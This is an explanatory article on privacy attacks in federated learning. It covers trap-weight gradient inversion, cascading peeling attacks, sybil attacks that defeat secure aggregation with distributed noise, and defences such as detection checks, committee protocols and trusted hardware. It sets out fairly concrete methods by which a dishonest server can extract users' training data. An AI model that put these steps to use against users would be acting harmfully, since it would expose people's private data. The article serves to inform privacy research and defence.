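The attack requires a fully connected layer with ReLU that receives the input more or less intact. Many image models start instead with convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image and mix neighboring pixels. The server can get around this by setting some filters to zero everywhere except at one position, so that they copy the image. Every layer then needs room for all the input values. Pooling layers, which merge neighboring values, don't meet this condition, and the photographs that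 Boenisch and colleagues extracted from two standard designs, VGG7 and ResNet20, came out compressed.

The server also needs access to individual updates. When Boenisch and colleagues averaged the gradients of 20 MNIST mini-batches before extraction, the share of data they recovered fell from 54 to 2 percent. In plain federated learning, the server can extract data before averaging, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent.

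The attack can also work against federated averaging, in which users take many training steps before reporting back. The server can subtract the returned weights from the ones it sent to get the sum of the gradients from those steps. If a neuron fired for only one data point throughout, each of its gradients is a multiple of that point, and so is their sum. In a test on a fully connected network, each user held five mini-batches of ten CIFAR10 pictures. The server recovered 58.4 percent of the pictures after one pass through the data and 62 percent after five.

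In convolutional networks, however, local training soon overwrites the zeros in the copying filters. On ImageNet, the distance between the original and extracted images rose from 0.0014 after one pass to about 139 after two.

A company that runs its own server can easily carry out this attack. Boenisch and colleagues added it to TensorFlow Federated, a standard software library, in minutes. With 50 simulated users, it recovered 44 percent of the data on CIFAR100, a version of CIFAR10 with more classes, compared with 20 percent for the passive attack. A server can also send trap weights to a few chosen users in a few rounds and train a useful model with everyone else.

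### Partial defenses

Boenisch and colleagues list several measures that make extraction harder, but don't claim that any of them guarantees privacy. Users can compute gradients over larger mini-batches and send only the average of several. The model can include pooling, or dropout, which randomly sets values to zero during training. It can also use an activation function such as leaky ReLU, which lets a little of every negative value through, so that every data point affects every neuron's gradients. The sigmoid and tanh functions are less promising because they have flat stretches that an adapted attack could exploit.

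The server normally chooses the architecture, including the activation function. Users might control the size of their mini-batches, but only if the app lets them.

Larger mini-batches also look like a weaker defense than they did in 2021. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026), the server subtracts each recovered point's contribution from the gradients, then searches what remains for more points. In the example with three points, the server already has (0.2, 0.8). It runs that point through its own copy of the model to calculate the point's contribution to the first neuron's gradients, then subtracts it. This leaves a bias gradient of 0.2 and a weight gradient of (0.10, 0.12). Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the third point, (0.5, 0.6). The calculation requires the label of the point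 being subtracted, but the server can try every label and keep the one that fits.

With 1,000 neurons and no tampering, the attack recovered about 95 percent of the photographs in ImageNet mini-batches of 128, while the older passive attack recovered 22 percent from mini-batches of 100. The share dropped to about 18 percent for mini-batches of 256, so larger mini-batches still offer some protection against a passive server. A malicious server that also adjusts the biases could recover over 90 percent of the examples in mini-batches of several hundred on many datasets.

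The results vary a lot by dataset, and on MNIST the passive version recovered less than 2 percent at a size of 128. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also tested only a single gradient step on networks that begin with a fully connected layer. The first images recovered tended to be unusual, which suggests that people whose data is unlike everyone else's are the most exposed.

### Can users detect the attack?

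Boenisch and colleagues argue that a user who receives trap weights can't be sure they didn't come from ordinary training, because training is random and the user can't see the data that supposedly shaped the model. Earlier work had shown that an attacker can pick natural-looking data to produce almost any weight update. For complex images, the best s is close to 1, so the overall distribution of the weights looks nearly normal. Poor performance on the user's own data doesn't prove tampering, since federated models often do badly for people with unusual data. With millions of users, each may be selected too rarely to compare the model across rounds.

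This shows that a user can't prove manipulation, but a cautious user can still skip the round after finding a pattern that honest training practically never produces. The published trap weights have such a pattern. In each row, the positive weights are the negative ones with the sign flipped, multiplied by s and shuffled, so sorting the row by size would reveal the match. An attacker could avoid the exact match by drawing the positive weights separately, though the negative weights would still be larger in magnitude on average.

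Three later papers argue that clients can detect these attacks. Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (ICLR 2024), focus on convolutional networks. A filter that copies its input has a single non-zero entry, so their check divides the largest entry of each first-layer filter by the sum of all the others. The ratio is infinite for a copying filter, but stayed below 0.3 in all the networks they measured. Boenisch and colleagues had suggested disguising the filters by replacing the non-zero entry, a 1, with another positive number, but that wouldn't change the ratio.

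Garov and colleagues did not test trap weights. They tested three other attacks on ResNet18, a standard convolutional network. Like trap weights, one of these sends the image through altered convolutions. It produced good reconstructions from only 5 percent of mini-batches because the network shrinks the image along the way. The researchers offer no check for networks that begin with a fully connected layer. They also don't think detection solves the problem. Their own attack, SEER, trains the shared model together with a secret decoder, so nobody has to edit the weights by hand. It recovered one image from 90 percent of CIFAR10 mini-batches of 128, and their checks caught none of the successful attempts.

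Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, go further and claim that such attacks can't be both effective and stealthy. They say that the other check by Garov and colleagues, which looks for a single data point dominating the gradient, misses trap weights, but that inspecting the filters would expose the attack on a convolutional network. Their own detector runs five training steps on 128 local examples and looks for abnormal jumps in the most vulnerable layers, which takes less than a second. It checks the first fully connected layer, so it might catch trap weights. However, the detection results they report are for a different, much cruder attack on ResNet18 that zeroes out most of the final layer.

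Wang and Li also argue that ordinary client software would reject or ignore an added layer. That is a good answer to Fowl's attack if the client's code comes from someone trustworthy, but it doesn't apply to trap weights, which don't add a layer.

The most recent of the three papers, *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025), develops new checks and tests them on four newer attacks, including SEER. It lists trap weights as already covered, citing the two earlier papers. All three papers call trap weights detectable, but none reports testing this. Their argument is based on the copying filters and is convincing for convolutional networks, but it remains unclear whether trap weights are detectable in a model that starts with a fully connected layer.

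Detection is also no help against the passive attack, which involves no tampering.

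## Fake participants against hardened federated learning, and a protocol without a server

Trap weights work poorly when the server sees only an average over many users. Secure aggregation enforces this averaging, and differential privacy adds noise. In their second paper, Boenisch and colleagues attacked federated learning with both protections. In the attack, the server fills a round with sybils, fake participants that it controls.

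### Masks that cancel out

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues at Google developed secure aggregation for phones, described in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016). Each pair of users agrees on a random number, which one user adds to their update and the other subtracts from theirs. Every message then looks random, but the random numbers cancel when the messages are added together.

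Suppose users A, B and C have the values 5, 9 and 2, and everyone keeps only the last two digits of any result. A and B agree on the number 37, A and C on 81, and B and C on 24.

| User | Value | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +37, +81 | 23 |
| B | 9 | −37, +24 | 96 |
| C | 2 | −81, −24 | 97 |

The messages add up to 216, and the last two digits, 16, are the correct total. A real update contains one such number for every weight.

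Phones often lose their connection partway through a round, which leaves some masks uncancelled. Users therefore secret-share their masks in advance, so that the remaining users can help the server remove the masks of anyone who drops out. But a dishonest server could claim that A had dropped out while holding A's message, and use the masks to read it. To prevent this, each user adds a second mask of their own, and for any given user, the others will help remove only one of the two kinds. With about a thousand users and a million weights, the protocol increases the data each user sends by 73 percent.

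The full protocol stays secure against an attacker who sees everything on the server and controls up to a third of the devices, according to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019). Users can't check that the attacker controls so few devices, because phones have no independent way to identify one another and the server relays all their messages, including those that set up the keys. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that a malicious server could use this to impersonate users, but judged the risk tolerable.

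### Three places to add noise

Even a correct sum can reveal something about one user, so differential privacy requires noise. Each user first clips their gradient, scaling it down to length c if its overall length exceeds c, which limits that user's influence on the sum. The noise multiplier σ sets how much Gaussian noise the sum should contain relative to c.

The server can add all the noise itself, which works only if users trust it to do so. With local noise, each user adds the full amount. With distributed noise, each of the M users in the round adds a small share, and secure aggregation hides the updates until the shares have added up. Boenisch and colleagues give the noise per user as

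local: N(0, σ²c²)

distributed: N(0, σ²c² / (M − 1))

where N(0, v) is a bell curve centered on zero with variance v. With 100 users, a noise multiplier of 0.1 and a clipping limit of 1, the standard deviations are as follows.

| Who adds the noise | Noise per user | Noise in the sum | Whom a user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server | none | 0.1 | The server |
| Each user in full (local) | 0.1 | 1.0 | Nobody |
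| Each user in part (distributed) | about 0.01 | about 0.1 | The other users |

Distributed noise keeps the sum about as accurate as when the server adds the noise, and the server never receives an update without noise. But each user's privacy now depends on 99 other users adding their share of the noise.

### A round with one genuine user

The attack exploits this dependence. The server registers sybils and, in a round when it wants to spy on someone, selects that person together with 99 sybils. The sybils send zeros and add no noise. Secure aggregation then correctly returns the sum of all 100 updates, which is the target's update with only its own small share of noise. Trap weights make that update easier to read.

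The attack violates the assumption that enough participants are honest, so it doesn't need to break any of the cryptography. In the example with three users, a server that controls B and C has their values, 9 and 2, and can subtract them from the total of 16 to get A's 5.

The theoretical privacy loss is very large. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a δ of one in 100,000, a standard calculation gives the target an epsilon of more than 5,000 for a single round.

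Dario Pasquini and colleagues had already found a way around secure aggregation that needs no sybils. In their attack, the server sends everyone except the target a model that produces zero gradients. Honest users would still add noise to those zeros, so distributed noise would still protect the target, whereas sybils defeat both protections. Requiring every participant to prove that they computed their gradient and noise correctly wouldn't stop a sybil attack, because the server could have its sybils compute theirs correctly and then subtract them from the aggregate.

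### Noisy copies

Boenisch and colleagues tested how many sybils the attack needs in a round with 50 participants, each holding 20 CIFAR10 pictures.

| Genuine users, including the target | Share of the target's pictures individually recoverable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% |
| 5 | 63.3% |
| 10 | 40.0% |
| 20 | 25.0% |
| 30 | 13.3% |
| 40 | 0% |

The paper's text gives 95 percent for the first row, but its table gives 86.7. "Individually recoverable" is a weaker claim here than it was for plain federated learning. The server can isolate a picture from all the others, but the picture is still noisy. Even with no other genuine users, the signal-to-noise ratio averaged 0.015, so the noise was much stronger than the typical picture.

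The server can remove some of this noise. Trap weights often put the same picture in the gradients of many neurons, up to 70 out of 1,000, each time with different noise. Averaging 70 copies would reduce the noise by a factor of about eight. The server doesn't know which copies belong together, so it discards the noisiest ones, groups the rest by similarity and averages each group. Text is easier to clean, because the server can replace each noisy word with the nearest real one. The attack did worse on film reviews that the model already classified correctly, because these produce gradients close to zero.

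Noise also protects some pictures less than others. Clipping limits the gradient of a whole layer, so a few neurons can keep large gradients if the rest are small, and the pictures in those large gradients stand out from the noise. A malicious server can arrange this. When Boenisch and colleagues did so for 100 of 1,000 neurons, the signal-to-noise ratio rose above 1.5, but they used only a tenth of the noise in the example above.

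The main weakness of these experiments is their very low noise multiplier of 0.1. Even if all users are honest, it gives an epsilon of around 90 per round, before accounting for the privacy gained by choosing users at random. Google's earlier system for its Android keyboard, Gboard, trained an English model with a multiplier of 7.38 and 6,500 phones per round, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. If those phones had split independent noise of that size between them, each would have added about 0.09, nine times as much as in the example. An isolated user's epsilon would still be over 100, which guarantees almost no privacy, but the stolen pictures would be much harder to recognize.

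### Would a company do this?

The attack requires an operator that can add fake devices, called sybils, and is willing to cheat. There is good evidence that an operator can add them. According to Boenisch and colleagues, Google researchers placed 189 sybils in the live Gboard system for a research project, and these trained alongside real users' phones. *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data* (Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues, 2020) describes the project. But 189 sybils would fill only 3 percent of a round of 6,500. To isolate one user, the server would need thousands more, or a much smaller round.

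There is no comparable evidence for the second part, and a company caught doing this would face serious consequences. Boenisch and colleagues suggest that a few employees might do it without the company's approval, since two or three people can often approve a change to its code. As with trap weights alone, the server could behave honestly in nearly every round.

Later researchers have acknowledged this weakness. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), from Google, lists susceptibility to sybils among the drawbacks of cryptographic aggregation. In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) describe another danger in DP-FTRL, the algorithm Gboard adopted for private training. DP-FTRL correlates the noise in each round with earlier noise, so training needs less noise overall. If users generate this noise jointly, a malicious server can repeat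 a round with different sybils, work out the earlier noise and recover raw updates from past rounds.

### Trust the server, add more noise or stay out

Boenisch and colleagues advise users to take part only if they trust the server, or to add enough noise locally that they don't have to trust anyone. In their blog post, they recommend that people who don't want to reveal their data to the operator stay out. Users rarely have the control over the app that they would need to add noise, and to stay out they need at least an opt-out setting.

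Local noise also has practical drawbacks, as Google found when it used this method to discover new words that people type in Gboard. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, report that the process took weeks and often found nothing in languages with few users. The protection was also weak. Against a server that looked at individual uploads, epsilon was 10 per device per day, or 70 per week by simple addition.

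Boenisch and colleagues blamed the attack on the imbalance of power between the server and its users. They would have liked a cryptographic protocol that always adds enough noise before the server sees the sum, but thought it would add too much overhead for large models. The lab's next paper removed the server instead.

### A committee in place of the server

In the protocol by Franzese and colleagues, the participants, or peers, do the server's work themselves. Each round goes as follows.

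1. **Election.** Every peer commits to some random bits before seeing anyone else's. The combined bits select a committee, and the choice is random as long as at least one peer is honest.
2. **Sharing.** Each peer trains on its own data and splits its update by secret sharing, with one piece for each committee member. A minority of the committee can't reconstruct or change an update.
3. **Proof.** Each peer proves to the committee that its hidden update has the right form.
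4. **Aggregation.** The committee computes the combined update from the pieces using secure multi-party computation. Every member sends the result to all peers, who accept the version that the majority sent.

The third step makes the protocol practical. Proving that an update came from honest training would take a lot of computation, so Franzese and colleagues combine updates using rules that tolerate dishonest ones as long as they have a valid form. In the version with the least overhead, each peer sends one bit per weight to indicate whether its value is above or below the shared value. A malicious peer can lie about the direction but can't send a million instead of a one. To check a hidden bit x, the committee computes x(1 − x), which is zero only if x is 0 or 1. It can check all the bits together in one random weighted sum.

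The committee has to be large enough that corrupt peers almost never form a majority. Franzese and colleagues aim to keep the chance of a corrupt majority below 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, and use 46 members in most of their tests. By their formula, that size is enough if about 10 percent of all peers are corrupt. At 20 percent, the chance would rise to about one in 800,000 per round.

In the one-bit version, aggregation with 1,000 peers and a model of 100,000 parameters took one committee member about 46 seconds of processor time per round, excluding network delays. A thousand rounds would take nearly 13 hours, which banks or hospitals could accept. The time grows in proportion to both the number of peers and the size of the model. With 6,500 phones and a model of 10 million parameters, the size of the largest in Google's new system, each round would take more than eight hours.

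The two other versions that Franzese and colleagues tested need fewer rounds and reach higher accuracy, but their rounds take about 6 and 30 times as long. Protection against bad updates is also incomplete. On CIFAR100, with 10 malicious peers out of 50, the most damaging of four attacks lowered the best accuracy of the slowest version from 48.0 to 32.8 percent.

The protocol protects confidentiality but not privacy, because every peer sees the exact combined update. Both that update and the finished model can leak information. Franzese and colleagues leave differential privacy to future work. The basic version also requires peers to stay online throughout a round, but increasing the committee from 46 to 60 members lets the protocol tolerate 10 percent of the committee's honest members dropping out.

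Sybils remain a problem too, because the protocol assumes a limit on the share of corrupt peers. A party that could register unlimited peers could take over the committee. A group of banks can prevent this by checking its members' identities, but this would be much harder with millions of anonymous phones.

### Google's move to trusted hardware

Gboard has used federated learning since 2017 and formal differential privacy since 2022, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). Users still had to trust the server. Google Research's *Synthetic and federated* describes the system as using "central differential privacy with a trusted server".

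Google's answer is the trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The hardware can also sign a fingerprint of the program running inside. In Google's new system, described in September 2026 in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, phones upload encrypted training data instead of gradients. Before uploading, the phone checks that a public log lists the programs that may process the data. A key service, also running in trusted hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs, which train the model inside the hardware and release it only after adding noise.

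This blocks the sybil attack as Boenisch and colleagues designed it, because the operator never sees a gradient and the program adds the full noise regardless of who else takes part. Rerunning a round would still be dangerous, for the same reason as asking PATE the same question repeatedly, so the key service records training progress. If training releases a model in round 200 and crashes in round 206, it can resume from any of rounds 200 to 205 but no earlier.

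In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, an English model trained with the new system matched the existing one on typing speed and on how often users changed its suggestions. It trained in three weeks instead of two months, and its privacy budget was a third as large, 0.215 instead of 0.641 measured in zCDP. With δ at one in ten billion, this converts to an epsilon of about 4.7 instead of 8.3. For discovering new words, Van Overveldt and Ramage report an epsilon of ln 3, or about 1.1, per device per week. The system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

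These guarantees depend on the hardware and on outsiders reading the published code. Tandon (2026) notes in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* that attacks on current hardware are known. Tandon also describes a related Google system that sorts transcripts from a voice recorder app into categories, with an epsilon of 1. The system runs only on ordinary processors, and models with more than 20 billion parameters are still a challenge.

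The new design also sends raw data off the phone, though in encrypted form. It therefore loses the original selling point of federated learning, which the European Union's data protection supervisor still considered an advantage in 2025.

Takagi and Hasegawa of Japan's LY Corporation propose keeping training on the phone and relying on less hardware. A small trusted module on the server combines the updates and adds the noise, while randomly chosen phones check its record of earlier rounds. A server that controls some of the phones can't ensure that those phones are chosen, so the chance of a forged record passing can be as low as one in 100 million.

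Google is also combining hardware with cryptography. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, say that earlier secure aggregation saw limited use because phones had to stay online through several rounds of messages. In their version, each phone sends a single encrypted message, and small committees of phones help decrypt only the noisy total. The server's part runs in trusted hardware, but individual data stays encrypted even there, so a flaw in the hardware alone wouldn't expose it. Google plans to use the system to measure how well Android's on-device safety features work. The system computes totals for statistics of this kind and does not yet train models.
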